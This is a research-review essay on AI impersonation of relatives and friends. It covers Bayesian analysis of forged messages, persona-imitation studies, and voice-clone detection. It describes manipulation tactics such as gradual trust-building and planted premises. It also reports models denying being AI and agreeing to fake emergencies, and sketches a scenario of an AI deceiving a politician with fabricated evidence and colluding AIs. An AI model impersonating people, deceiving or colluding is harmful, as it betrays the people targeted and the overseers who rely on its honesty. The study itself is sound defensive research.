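More generally, if *c* is the prior probability of the claim and *g* is the prior probability that the sender is genuine, the accusation arrives with probability *a* = 0.8*g* + 0.5(1 − *g*) when the claim is true and *b* = 0.02*g* + 0.5(1 − *g*) when it is false. The claim then has probability *ca* / (*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*). With *c* at 0.10, this gives:

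| Probability that the sender is genuine, before the message | Belief in the claim, after | Probability that the sender is genuine, after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The calculation shows how trust in a person transfers to a claim. If Ruth knew that an impostor had written the message, her belief in the theft would stay at 0.10. Because she thinks the message is probably from her mother, she comes to believe the theft is about twice as likely to have happened as not. Her belief rises this much even though she allows for a one in twenty chance of forgery, so knowing that forgeries exist doesn't protect her much.

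The example also shows how a strange claim undermines a disguise. A real mother would make this accusation only about one time in ten, while an impostor would make it half the time, so the accusation is evidence of an impostor. The effect is stronger for stranger claims. If Ruth had put the chance of theft at 0.01, the same message would raise it only to 0.15, and the chance that her mother had written it would be about one half.

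The 0.5 chance that an impostor would accuse Danny is the most doubtful number in the example. An impostor who only wanted to frame Danny would accuse him every time. If Ruth expected that, her belief should reach only 0.57, and the probability that her mother was the sender should fall to 0.65. If she instead expects impostors to ask for money, an accusation with no request might even reassure her that the sender is her mother.

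Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, describe two models from philosophy that work this way. In one, by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, an unreliable source is no more informative than a coin flip, like the impostor here. In the other, by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, a source's word can count as evidence for the opposite, as when a used-car dealer recommends one car over another. If Ruth discovered the forgery and decided that someone was trying to frame her brother, she might reasonably trust him more than before.

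Collins and colleagues also tested whether people reason like this. In one experiment, people rated how convincing a claim was, then learned who had made it and rated it again. One claim was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, and the speaker was Michael, described as either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. In another experiment, people judged the speaker. They trusted a speaker less after an unexpected claim, and gave more weight to claims from speakers they thought were reliable. So people revise their views of both the claim and the speaker, at least for strangers in short written scenarios. But these participants were told who was speaking and only had to judge how reliable he was. Someone who gets an odd message that seems to be from her mother might conclude that her mother is confused long before she suspects a forgery, and would then go on believing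 the rest of what the forger wrote.

Hume doubted that people always discount strange claims as they should. He thought we readily reject moderately unlikely stories but sometimes accept utterly absurd ones, because wonder is pleasant. Fear isn't pleasant, but it could plausibly have a similar effect on someone who reads that her mother is being robbed.

### Gradual requests

An impostor can avoid much of the suspicion that a strange request would raise by working up to it. A request, like a claim, can give an impostor away because Ruth can compare how often her mother would make it with how often an impostor would. Her mother would hardly ever text out of the blue to tell Ruth to ring a solicitor and keep it from Danny. But she might well ask what day Danny came round last week, then whether he seemed worried about money, and then whether Ruth would mind not mentioning it.

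An impostor can use ordinary messages to gain Ruth's trust before making the accusation. Suppose the sender begins with three claims that Ruth already put at 0.90, such as that the boiler man came on Tuesday. With the same figures as before, a real mother would make each claim about 72% of the time and an impostor 50%, so the probability that the sender is genuine rises from 0.95 to 0.98. After the accusation, that probability falls only to 0.92, and Ruth's belief in the theft reaches 0.76, compared with 0.66 without the earlier messages. The three messages should increase her trust only if she assumes that impostors make this kind of small talk less often than real mothers do.

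Hints can also make the accusation less surprising. Sperber and colleagues describe how a speaker can persuade a vigilant listener by first offering premises the listener will accept. In their example, Barbara thinks that her and Andy's friend Steve has a girlfriend, but Andy doubts it. She remarks that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately, and Andy can draw the conclusion himself. This is honest if the visits are real, but a forger can invent the premises. If Ruth has come to believe that Danny is in debt and has been asking about their mother's bank card, she might put the chance of theft at 0.30 before anyone accuses him. If she still puts the chance that the sender is her mother at 0.95, the accusation raises the chance of theft to 0.88 and lowers the chance that her mother wrote it only to 0.91.

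A perfect reasoner wouldn't fall for the hints, because she would remember that they came from the same sender as the accusation and are worthless if that sender is an impostor. The order of the claims wouldn't matter to her, and twelve texts over three weeks would leave her with the same beliefs as one long text. Real people seem unlikely to track sources this carefully, and Hovland and Weiss give some reason to think that people forget where they read something. They check a new message against whatever comes to mind, which by the third week includes things the impostor has told them. Even Ruth's idea of how her mother normally writes would eventually be based partly on forged messages, since these are in the same thread as the real ones.

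### Are there limits to persuasion?

In the worked example, a single message never moves Ruth's belief beyond 0.82, the level it would reach if her mother had really written the message. The impostor can use her mother's influence but adds none of its own. Superpersuasion would require much more influence than that, and people who write about AI risk disagree about whether anything could have it.

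Sceptics on AI forums accept that AI systems may become as persuasive as a good salesman, or even a charismatic leader. They doubt that any system could work like a hypnotist, let alone control people completely, partly because people know what they are dealing with. Early cinema audiences are supposed to have ducked when a grainy train came towards them, but audiences didn't run for the exits as films became more realistic, because they knew they were in a cinema. Similarly, a man will send his mother flowers because she asks him to and will be sad if he doesn't, but he can close his laptop if a chatbot nags him.

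Impersonation removes this obstacle. Ruth doesn't know she is dealing with a machine, so everything that gives her mother influence over her, including the thought of her mother's disappointment, now helps the sender. The obstacle may also be weaker than it looks. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) reports a study in which people rated the credibility of health dialogues that were all written by AI. Those who realised this gave an average rating of 4.11, and those who thought a human was responsible gave 4.18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups were based on participants' own guesses, so the study doesn't cleanly test the effect of labelling a dialogue as AI-written. Finding a health dialogue credible is also very different from doing what a chatbot asks. Still, the result suggests that recognising a machine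 doesn't automatically make people doubt it.

The sceptics also argue that words have limited power. A brilliant persuader that can only send text is like a brilliant chess program with only half its pieces, which will lose to a mediocre player. The persuader doesn't know exactly what a person is thinking, and it has no money, status or company to offer in return for cooperation. The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence, however great, could find ten words that would make him kill himself.

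He is probably right, even if the speaker poses as his mother, because she couldn't find the words either. But what words can get someone to do depends on who seems to be saying them. The five words "Dad's in hospital, come now" would send most people across the country if they came from their mother. An impostor can get people to do roughly what they would already do for the real person, such as lend money, keep secrets or fall out with a brother, but not commit murder. The sceptics' point about having nothing to offer also still applies in the long run, because an impostor can't keep a promise to come for Sunday lunch.

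Their third reason, which they call the fingerprint argument, is that copying the few properties that make an object useful is much easier than also copying the many that don't matter to its function. Anyone can print toy money that works in a board game, but counterfeiting real banknotes is very hard because they carry so many incidental details. An electric car does the same job as a petrol car and could perhaps be made to sound like one, but a suspicious buyer can look under the bonnet, then take the engine apart, then ring the manufacturer. The forger has to get every detail right without knowing which ones the inspector will check.

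The argument that perfect copies are hard to make is convincing, but a copy's flaws protect Ruth only if she looks for them. Most people don't examine banknotes, and hardly anyone examines a text from their mother. A text also conveys only her mother's wording, her punctuation and the time she pressed send, so a forger has far less to get right than someone impersonating her in person. Even if Ruth notices something odd, her real mother could sound that way because she is tired, in a hurry or using a new phone. The argument is much stronger if Ruth moves the conversation to a channel that carries more detail or asks for independent proof of identity.

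On the other side of the debate, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on another AI forum, argues that an AI wouldn't need extraordinary powers to take over a country. Lenin and Hitler did it with ordinary human abilities, so an AI that was only a little better could do it by backing several human allies at once and dropping those who made no progress. It could start with vulnerable people, since some chatbot users have already wrecked their lives over delusions their chatbots encouraged, or concentrate on the heads of AI companies.

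The historical part of this argument is weak. The essay concedes that most people with such ambitions fail, and those who succeeded had parties, armies and a crisis to exploit, so their careers are weak evidence of what persuasion can do alone. The essay also accepts that the users with delusions are probably more mentally ill than average, and simply assumes that smarter systems will affect other people too. Several readers object that persuasion depends on more than words, and one points out that the same words work differently coming from a large, frightening man, a small child or an AI. Another suspects that superhuman persuasion will arrive well after superhuman mathematics, because evolution has long been improving human persuasion but not human mathematics. Experiments that compare AI systems with human persuaders can test that last point directly. But the essay's basic claim, that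 modest advantages can be enough, is stronger for impersonation than for seizing power, because Ruth's deceiver only needs to be about as persuasive as her mother.

Other writers on these forums expect that powerful AI systems would be extremely persuasive because people would have come to depend on them. In one of their scenarios, an AI tells a busy politician that a long-standing adviser is secretly undermining him. The AI has been right about many surprising things before, and it can filter and summarise what he reads. An AI has also fabricated a think-tank report that seems to confirm the story, and some of his constituent emails are synthetic. Like Ruth, he is being turned against someone he has good reason to trust, but the AI advising him doesn't pretend to be someone else. The scenario assumes that the AI wants to deceive him, that other AI systems go along with it, and that nobody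 has taken precautions. Critics say that politicians have always had biased advisers, and that the scenario describes deference to a competent adviser more than persuasion.

The part about confirmation also applies to Ruth. Suppose that after the message from her mother, she gets the same accusation from her aunt, and that she is again 95% sure of the sender and treats the two messages as independent. Her belief that Danny is guilty rises from 0.66 to 0.97. She also becomes more confident that her mother wrote the first message, with the probability rising from 0.79 back to 0.95. If one impostor wrote both messages, she has counted a single source twice. A human fraudster would have to learn to write like two different women, while a sender with a language model and both women's old messages could imitate the aunt with little more effort than the mother.

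## Tests of imitating a known person in writing

Researchers can test whether a language model with the mother's old messages could pass for her, using volunteers in Ruth's place. This is harder for the model than the ordinary Turing test, in which a judge chats with a stranger and decides whether the stranger is human. Models already do well at the ordinary test. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that judges took GPT-4.5, playing an invented character, for a human more than 70% of the time. But those judges had no earlier knowledge of the character to compare its messages with. Ruth has known her mother for decades and could notice when a message sounds human but doesn't sound like her.

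### Three-minute chats with someone the judge knows

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) recruited 114 judges who each knew at least one of 12 individuals, some as close family and some only slightly. A judge chatted by text for three minutes with either the individual or a model imitating them, then decided which one it was and gave a rating from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human). Each chat started from a set topic. General topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, mainly tested style, while personal ones, such as a favourite holiday, also tested knowledge. The researchers delayed the models' replies to match the imitated person's typing speed.

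Some of the systems were large commercial models that worked from instructions and one sample chat of 15 to 38 messages. The others were versions of a much smaller model fine-tuned on the person's messages. Most systems could also draw on memories that a program had summarised from the person's message history.

| Who the judge was chatting with | Pass rate | Average rating, general topics | Average rating, personal topics |
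|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions and memories | 5.41% | 2.33 | 1.82 |
| o1, instructions and memories | 12.50% | 1.77 | 2.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructions and memories | 25.00% | 2.79 | 3.06 |
| Small model fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memories | 25.43% | 3.08 | 2.53 |
| Small model fine-tuned on 4,000 examples, with memories | 35.14% | 2.81 | 4.11 |
| Small model fine-tuned on all available messages, no memories | 42.11% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
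| Small model fine-tuned on all available messages, with memories | 44.44% | 3.19 | 4.17 |
| The real person | 70.53% | 4.39 | 5.05 |

The best fine-tuned model passed in 44.44% of its conversations (48 of 108), and the best model working from instructions passed in 25.00%. GPT-4o and o1 kept writing replies that were too polished and professional, and all three large models were so enthusiastic that judges often spotted them even when they got the personal details right. The small model had learned the person's writing style from the messages, and 500 examples were enough for it to match Claude.

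The real people passed in only 70.53% of their conversations. In the other 84 of 285, the judge decided that a friend or relative was a machine. A perfect copy would presumably have passed about as often as the real people, so the 44.44% should be compared with 70.53% rather than 100%. The judges may also have been leaning towards "AI" by the end, because nearly three quarters of the conversations were with models and the researchers told the judges after each one whether they had talked to a person or a model.

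These mistakes about real people also make suspicion a poor guide. Suppose Ruth judges as well as these volunteers did and, as in the earlier example, 95% of the senders are genuine. Out of 10,000 conversations, 9,500 are with real mothers, and she wrongly rejects about 2,800 of them. The other 500 are with impostors, and she correctly rejects about 278. Only about one in eleven of her rejections is right, so if all she has to go on is a feeling that the messages don't sound like her mother, she should still be 91% sure that they are from her mother. In ordinary life she wouldn't be expecting a machine, so she would probably reject far fewer real mothers but also let more impostors through.

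Only the judges' experience with AI and how often they texted the person predicted how well they did. Closeness didn't help by itself, and judges had trouble even with siblings and good friends if they rarely texted each other. A son whose mother always phones him may therefore be easier to fool in writing than a colleague who gets ten messages a week from her. Ruth, who has years of texts from her mother, is better placed than most to spot an imitation. The judges were mostly computer science students in their early twenties, and Shi and colleagues suspect that other people would do worse, though they didn't test any.

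### A machine against the person's own friends

A pass rate of 44% would be less impressive if a human could do just as well. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison with a test called the Personal Imitation Game. A judge chats in one room with two players she knows, identified only as X and Y. One behaves normally and the other pretends to be him. They have ten minutes to plan something together, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and then the judge says which player is the real one. The winning side gets prize money, but anyone who asks personal questions unrelated to the task forfeits it, because a question about last year's birthday present would expose the impostor at once.

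The researchers first ran the game with ten groups of three friends and no AI. The judges found the real person in 17 of 30 rounds, about as many as they would have by tossing a coin. Those who guessed wrong still reported being 72% sure, on average.

Of the three closest groups, judges in two got every round right and judges in the third got every round wrong. With so few groups, this could easily be chance, but Wellyanto and colleagues suggest that closeness helps the impostor as much as the judge. If so, the human best able to write as Ruth's mother would be another family member.

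For the second part, the lead author had a model imitate him. The system retrieved text from an archive of 434,085 messages from 2013 to 2024, and the model was not fine-tuned. He also prepared personality test results, a description of his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography for it. The judges were 20 of his friends, who had known him for 2 to 13 years. They knew that one player in each round was pretending, but not that any player was a machine.

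In ten rounds, the author was absent, and a friend and the AI both imitated him. The judges picked the AI in 7. In another twenty rounds, the AI played against the author himself, and the judges picked the author in 13. Coin tosses would give a split at least this lopsided about 34% of the time in the first set and 26% in the second. As one would guess, the AI may imitate the author better than his friends do but be less convincing than the author himself, though these results don't establish either.

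The order of the rounds also makes the results harder to interpret. Before the judges chatted with the real author, they had read the AI's messages in an earlier round, and half of them had spent that round imitating him. The author was also answering two chats at once. The study tested imitation of only one person, who had designed the system and chosen the judges from among his friends. The model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, was well out of date by the time the study appeared.

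At the end, before revealing the trick, the researchers asked whether any of the players had seemed like an AI, and the answers may be more telling. Six of the 20 said yes. The other 14 had spent the session looking for an impostor but had apparently never considered that it might be a machine.

### Strangers are easier to satisfy

In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared judges who knew the imitated person with judges who didn't. A volunteer gave them 72,652 private messages spanning about ten years. The researchers then asked the volunteer and five AI systems built from those messages everyday and opinion questions. Judges saw the six replies in random order and ranked them by how likely each was to be the volunteer's own.

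Five of the judges were strangers who had read a short profile of the volunteer's education, work and background. They ranked one system's replies first more often than the real ones. The other seven had been friends of the volunteer for at least three years. They ranked the real replies first most often, and a lead that large over the best system would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Strangers can judge only whether a reply is what a person with that profile would probably say, and language models are very good at producing probable answers. Real people are less typical than their profiles, which may be why the strangers chose the real replies less often.

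This is good evidence that knowing someone helps, though it comes from only twelve judges and one volunteer. The systems used a small model, and the judges saw single replies and couldn't ask follow-up questions. Guo and colleagues also excluded the volunteer's close relatives, so nobody in the study was in Ruth's position.

*Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes an early experiment in which researchers trained GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, asked him and the model the same ten questions, and mixed each of his answers with four of the model's. Experts on his work picked the real answer 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People with no background in philosophy did little better than guess. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), 15 postgraduate students compared a model's reply in a Twitter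 conversation with the one the user had sent. Seven thought the real reply sounded more like the user, five thought the model's did, and three thought both sounded like the user.

Studies of strangers are sometimes cited as evidence about people who know each other. Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh (2025), in *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation*, argue that researchers worry about faked pictures and voices but neglect faked writing. They say that anyone with a good home computer can now fine-tune a model on one person's emails, and that nobody else can monitor what it produces. Hidden watermarks help little because short texts have so little room for them. As evidence that the imitations are good enough, they cite a study in which evaluators rated more than half of the emails from such models as genuine, even though the researchers had primed them to be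 suspicious. But that study, *Panza* (2024), describes its impersonation test as a check on whether the emails sounded believably human, and it tested separately whether people could recognise the author's style. The figure is therefore closer to the result of an ordinary Turing test than to a measure of whether a model could fool a relative.

Their general point still holds. Shi and colleagues' judges knew the people being imitated, and a model much smaller than the commercial ones still fooled them in 44% of chats. Iofinova and colleagues also point out that academics work only with data they can obtain ethically, whereas criminals can use private correspondence that hackers have stolen and published. Published research may therefore understate what is possible.

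### Style

A good imitation of Ruth's mother has to match her writing style, memories and opinions. Models are not equally good at all three, and how well they match her style depends heavily on how they learned it.

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave several models five writing samples from each of 400 ordinary people, plus a summary of another text by the same person, and had the models write that text in the person's style. Software then classified whether the result and the original had the same author. It matched them for about 96% of the emails and at least 94% of the news articles, but for only 50% to 66% of the forum posts and around 20% of the blog posts.

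The high figures are less impressive than they look, because the software was evidently responding in part to what the texts were about. When the models had only the summary and no samples, it still accepted about 85% of the emails and 93% of the news articles. Raising the number of samples from two to ten also made very little difference. The emails came from the energy company Enron, whereas a mother's texts to her daughter probably have more in common with the blogs and forums, where people write informally and each in their own way.

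Newer models still struggle to imitate individual writers. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models that were available in January 2026, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model read three reviews by each of 100 Amazon reviewers, then wrote product reviews in that person's style. Five of the six got past the authorship software between 0% and 2.5% of the time. Gemini got past it 32.5% of the time, but largely by copying. It reused about 700 sentences word for word under each of two sets of instructions, even though one set told it not to copy. The reviewers repeated only 58 sentences between their own reviews.

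Copying a mother's past messages might work quite well on a person, since real parents also repeat themselves. But copying can only reproduce what she has already written, so it couldn't produce the claim that Danny is stealing from her, which she has never made in writing.

Gupta and Ishihara also found that reviewers who wrote in much the same way every time were easier for five of the six models to imitate. An unusual style made no reliable difference, so Ruth's mother's double spaces don't protect her. If anything, she would be safer if she used them only sometimes.

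Another study gives its result in its title, *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026). Gupta and Ishihara mention a more elaborate kind of attack that succeeded in up to 78% of attempts. All of these studies used software as the judge, though, and a daughter would notice different things. A program can measure how often someone writes "the", while Ruth would be more likely to notice that her mother has started calling her "dear".

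Models seem to imitate writers better after fine-tuning than when they are given only instructions and a few examples. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers compared imitations of 30 well-known authors by fine-tuned models and by expert human writers. They preferred the AI's style for every author except Tony Tulathimutte, for whom they chose the AI only 18% of the time. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that expert readers strongly preferred human writing when the model worked from instructions and examples, but preferred the model's writing after fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues found the same advantage for fine-tuning with far less material than a novelist's collected works. The poor results from a handful of samples therefore seem to reflect the method more than any limit on what models can imitate. But the readers were comparing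 two imitations, so their preferences don't show whether they would mistake the model's writing for the author's.

A model can pick up someone's writing habits but use them too often or at the wrong time. The friends in the Personal Imitation Game complained about too many emojis and about "Yo bruh" appearing three times in the same format. One noticed that the AI said "let's gooooo" near the start of a conversation, when the author usually says it at the end.

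People also write differently to different people. An early version of the author's system drew only on his WhatsApp messages, which were mostly to family, and was polite and reserved. A version that drew only on his Tinder messages was aggressively flirty. For a sender imitating Ruth's mother writing to Ruth, the messages between the two of them, which are on their phones, would be much more useful than the mother's emails to the council.

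### Shared memories

Access to memories raised the average rating of Shi and colleagues' best model on personal topics from 3.50 to 4.17. On general topics its rating fell from 3.48 to 3.19. That drop could be due to chance, but the researchers did notice models forcing remembered details into conversations where they didn't belong. The real people also got higher ratings on personal topics than on general ones, so talking about shared experiences can help a genuine sender prove who she is too.

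A model may have a memory available and still fail to use it when a friend would. In one round of the Personal Imitation Game, the real author mentioned New Orleans, where he and the judge had been to a bachelor party, and the judge recognised him from that. The AI, in the same conversation, didn't react. In another round, the AI brought up the Temple of Dendur, an Egyptian temple in a New York museum, for no obvious reason. The puzzled judge looked it up and wasn't sure his friend had ever been to New York.

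So an impostor could fairly easily mention the flooded tent in a message to Ruth, but would find it harder to respond properly if Ruth alluded to something else from the same holiday. Some of what a mother knows isn't in her messages. Wellyanto and colleagues found that basic facts about a person's life rarely come up in chats, presumably because both people already know them, so they added the autobiography to supply them. An impostor who had only the messages would have to infer these facts or do without them.

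In Shi and colleagues' study, judges who asked about the present almost always identified the models. Questions that worked included ones about the recent Super Bowl half-time show and where the person was at that moment. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't work, because the models stayed in character and denied it. Tricks for making a chatbot reveal itself worked little better, because the ones people knew were out of date.

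The models in that study all dated from 2024 and had no live information. A system that can search the web could now describe the half-time show as well as anyone. Without some access to the mother's life, though, it still couldn't describe the weather outside her kitchen or identify who had just come to the door. Questions about the person's own day should therefore remain a useful test for longer than questions about the news, provided Ruth knows the answers or can find them out.

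Even that access is becoming more common. Wellyanto and colleagues note that in August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. People will mostly use it to answer their own texts, but it gives a single program access to the old messages, today's messages and the real channel. Someone who took over the mother's computer might get all three. The people she writes to have no say in whether she connects the plugin.

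### Opinions

In Guo and colleagues' study, fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter. Retrieval and memory helped most with questions about opinions and preferences, and systems that combined the two methods did best. Asked which films and programmes the volunteer liked, a system with retrieval gave action and fantasy, such as *The Lord of the Rings*, while a system with both retrieval and fine-tuning gave mostly science fiction, such as *Interstellar*. Both replies sound like a real person's, and only someone who knows the volunteer could tell which is wrong.

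A larger study suggests models are poor at working out what a particular person thinks. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of nearly 1,800 people by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic choices. The people and their twins then answered new questions in 19 studies, covering 164 outcomes such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job.

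The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The researchers also measured accuracy by how close the two answers were, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. The same model scored 0.734 with no personal information and 0.746 with only basic facts such as age, sex, income and politics. Adding hundreds of other answers about the person barely improved accuracy over the basic facts alone, but it raised the correlation from 0.145 to 0.20.

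An earlier study of twins built from two-hour interviews had much more encouraging results. It reported 85% accuracy, relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. Peng and colleagues point out that its correlations compared different questions for one person, whereas theirs compare different people on one question. The first kind can be high even when a twin captures nothing distinctive about the person. For example, almost everyone likes holidays more than tax forms, so a twin that has learned this will match nearly anybody across those two questions. To imitate Ruth's mother, a model has to reproduce the ways she differs from other mothers.

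However, an impostor doesn't have to get many answers right, because it chooses what to write about, whereas Peng and colleagues chose the questions in their studies. The accusation against Danny only has to be something Ruth can imagine her mother saying, which doesn't require predicting the mother's views on hiring algorithms. The model would have more difficulty if Ruth replied with a question of her own, such as whether they should still have Danny round for Christmas. It would then tend to answer as a typical woman of 84 would. That answer might be the first thing in the conversation to sound wrong to Ruth if her real mother would forgive Danny anything.

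### How far the results carry over

Unlike Ruth, most of these judges knew they were looking for an impostor. Wellyanto and colleagues think a copy that survives this kind of scrutiny would pass more easily in everyday life, where people assume others are who they say they are. That seems right, so the pass rates could understate how often a copy would fool her. The test chats also took place on research websites, and a message in the thread where her mother has always texted would be far more credible from the start.

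Other features of the tests made imitation easier for the machine. Judges in the Personal Imitation Game couldn't ask the personal questions that Ruth would naturally ask, and those in the Individual Turing Test couldn't ask any questions. The imitated people had all agreed to it and supplied their own messages, and one wrote his life story for the purpose. Someone who wanted to imitate Ruth's mother would usually have less material. Some differences made imitation harder than it would be in a real deception and others made it easier, but nobody has measured by how much, so we can't adjust the 44% to estimate how often a real deception would succeed.

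The chats also lasted only three or ten minutes, while turning Ruth against her brother would take weeks. Shi and colleagues' fine-tuned models often changed the subject or their opinion abruptly. A judge might excuse this once but would surely notice by the tenth time, though Ruth might put the slips down to her mother's age. None of the tests were long enough to show which is more likely.

None of these tests measured whether the judges came to believe anything they were told. The conversations were about pizza, holidays and stranded elephants, and the same model might pass less often if it made an accusation or asked for money. Shi and colleagues found that every model they tried eventually agreed to invent an emergency to ask for money, but they didn't measure whether anyone would have sent it.

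## Tests of cloned voices and staged calls

If the accusation against Danny came by phone, Ruth could judge it by her mother's voice as well as her mother's words. In most studies of voice clones, volunteers listen to short recordings. Very few studies have tested what people do when they answer a phone call that uses a cloned voice.

### Matching a voice and spotting a machine

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service and ran two tests. In the first, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and decided whether both had the same speaker. Nobody told them that some of the voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83.3% of the time. The median was 100% for two real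 clips of one speaker and 11.1% for two people with similar voices.

In the second test, another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If Ruth judged callers as accurately as these listeners and 95% of her callers were genuine, only about one in eleven of those she rejected would be a clone, almost the same as the figure for text messages. The two tests used separate groups of listeners, although *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, a 2026 paper on voices as proof of identity, says the same listeners did both. The results therefore don't show whether the people who accept a clone as a particular speaker also take it for a human.

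The clips averaged only about five seconds. Listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech, so Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. Listeners mentioned background noise as a clue 79 times, but it had no significant effect on how well they did. Everyone classified six of the recordings correctly, and all six were of real people, with audible mouth clicks, "um"s and "ah"s.

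*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 50 British listeners in each. The first two each used 40 real and 40 artificial voices. The artificial voices were clones in one experiment and fully synthetic in the other, meaning that they didn't imitate anyone in particular. The third combined all 120 voices. The researchers removed breaths, clicks and background noise from all the recordings, including the real ones.

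| Voices in the experiment | Real voices judged human | Clones judged human | Fully synthetic voices judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and fully synthetic | 81% | – | 41% |
| Real and cloned | 62% | 58% | – |
| All three | 72% | 70% | 39% |

Listeners judged 58% of the clones to be human in the second experiment and 70% in the third. Both figures are close to the share of real voices they judged human, so they could barely tell clones from real people, if at all. All three experiments used the same real recordings, but the share judged human ranged from 62% to 81%. Lavan and colleagues suggest that real people sound more human next to obvious fakes, and that good clones make listeners second-guess themselves.

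The university's headline for the results, *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*, is roughly true of the clones, at least for single, tidied-up sentences in strangers' voices. But listeners could usually tell that the fully synthetic voices were artificial.

Detection rates also depend on the type of system that produced the fake. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) reports that listeners detected 61.3% to 65.9% of fakes from commercial systems and from systems built like language models, compared with 75.4% to 76.8% from two other types, one traditional and one more recent. Listeners improved over successive rounds. However, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake voices but did not make them better at identifying the fakes.

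In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 people marked the parts of recordings that they suspected were artificial. They did worse than chance on speech that was artificial throughout. Yet they rated artificial and real speech differently for qualities such as expressiveness, so they seem to have heard a difference without recognising it as a sign of artificial speech.

### Sounding human and sounding like a sister

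A test of whether a voice seems real doesn't measure whether a listener would take it for a relative's. Suppose a caller claims to be Danny's sister Ruth. The voice could sound human but not like Ruth, or it could sound like Ruth but not quite human, and Danny might blame that on a bad line.

Tang and Groh (2026) studied this second question on a much larger scale in *VIPBench*. They collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners, who compared recordings of 100 public figures with other real recordings, clones and blends of two voices. The table shows their main results alongside those of Barrington and colleagues.

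| Clips in the pair | "Same person": Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | "Same person": Tang and Groh (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real clip and a clone of that person | 83.3% | 59% |
| Real clips of two different people | 11.1% | 26% |

Tang and Groh's 59% suggests that their clones were much less convincing, but their listeners also failed to match two clips of the same real person nearly a third of the time. The recordings came from different interviews and podcasts, and people sound different from one occasion to the next. When both clips came from the same recording, listeners matched them 91% of the time.

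A fairer measure sets the score for two different people at 0% and the score for the real person at 100%. On this scale, Tang and Groh's clones scored 77% (33 points out of 43) and Barrington and colleagues' scored 81% (72.2 out of 88.9), so the two studies agree quite well. But for 26% of Tang and Groh's clone pairs, most listeners thought they were hearing two different people.

Danny wouldn't have a real clip of Ruth to compare with the caller, only his memory of her voice. Tang and Groh explain that people recognise familiar voices from long-term memory and are considerably less accurate at matching two unfamiliar ones. In 78% of their trials, the listener couldn't pick out the first speaker's name from a short list, so their results are mostly about strangers, whereas Danny has been listening to his sister all his life.

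### Does knowing the person help?

There are reasons to expect that knowing Ruth's voice would help Danny detect a clone. One is the finding in the title of a 2025 paper by Kanber, Lally and colleagues, *Representations of personally-familiar voices are better resolved in the brain*. But familiarity could also make him easier to fool. Earlier research that Tang and Groh cite found that people who know a speaker are less likely to mistake two recordings of that speaker for two different people. Danny knows how Ruth sounds when she has a cold, is tired or has been crying, so he may accept an odd-sounding clone that a stranger would reject.

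Results are mixed on whether knowing a voice helps people detect a clone. In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025) asked 28 Spanish listeners to classify clips as natural or artificial. For interviews with Spanish celebrities, listeners were right 76.7% of the time when they knew the voice and 73.9% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. An earlier survey of 200 people had suggested a much bigger gap, about 80% for familiar voices and 50% for unfamiliar ones. Familiarity with the language seemed to matter more, with listeners scoring 65.8% on Spanish clips but only 55.2% on Japanese ones, which hardly any of them could understand. They also did better on Spanish interviews (74.5%) than on Spanish audiobooks (57.5%), perhaps because clones reproduce the hesitations and half-finished words of ordinary talk poorly.

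Hope McVean, a doctoral student at Lancaster University, found that familiarity with a speaker might even make fakes harder to spot. In CREST's *Synthetic celebs, fabricated family*, she reports that 120 listeners correctly identified 63% of fakes of Donald Trump, but about 73% of fakes of Linus Sebastian, who has a smaller following. One listener thought the speaker was an idiot and concluded that it must really be Trump. The test used only two speakers, so the difference may just mean that the Trump clone was better. But the listener's reasoning suggests that people who know someone well may listen for what that person would say and pay less attention to the sound. A clone of Ruth's mother that complained about the boiler man might be more convincing for the same reason.

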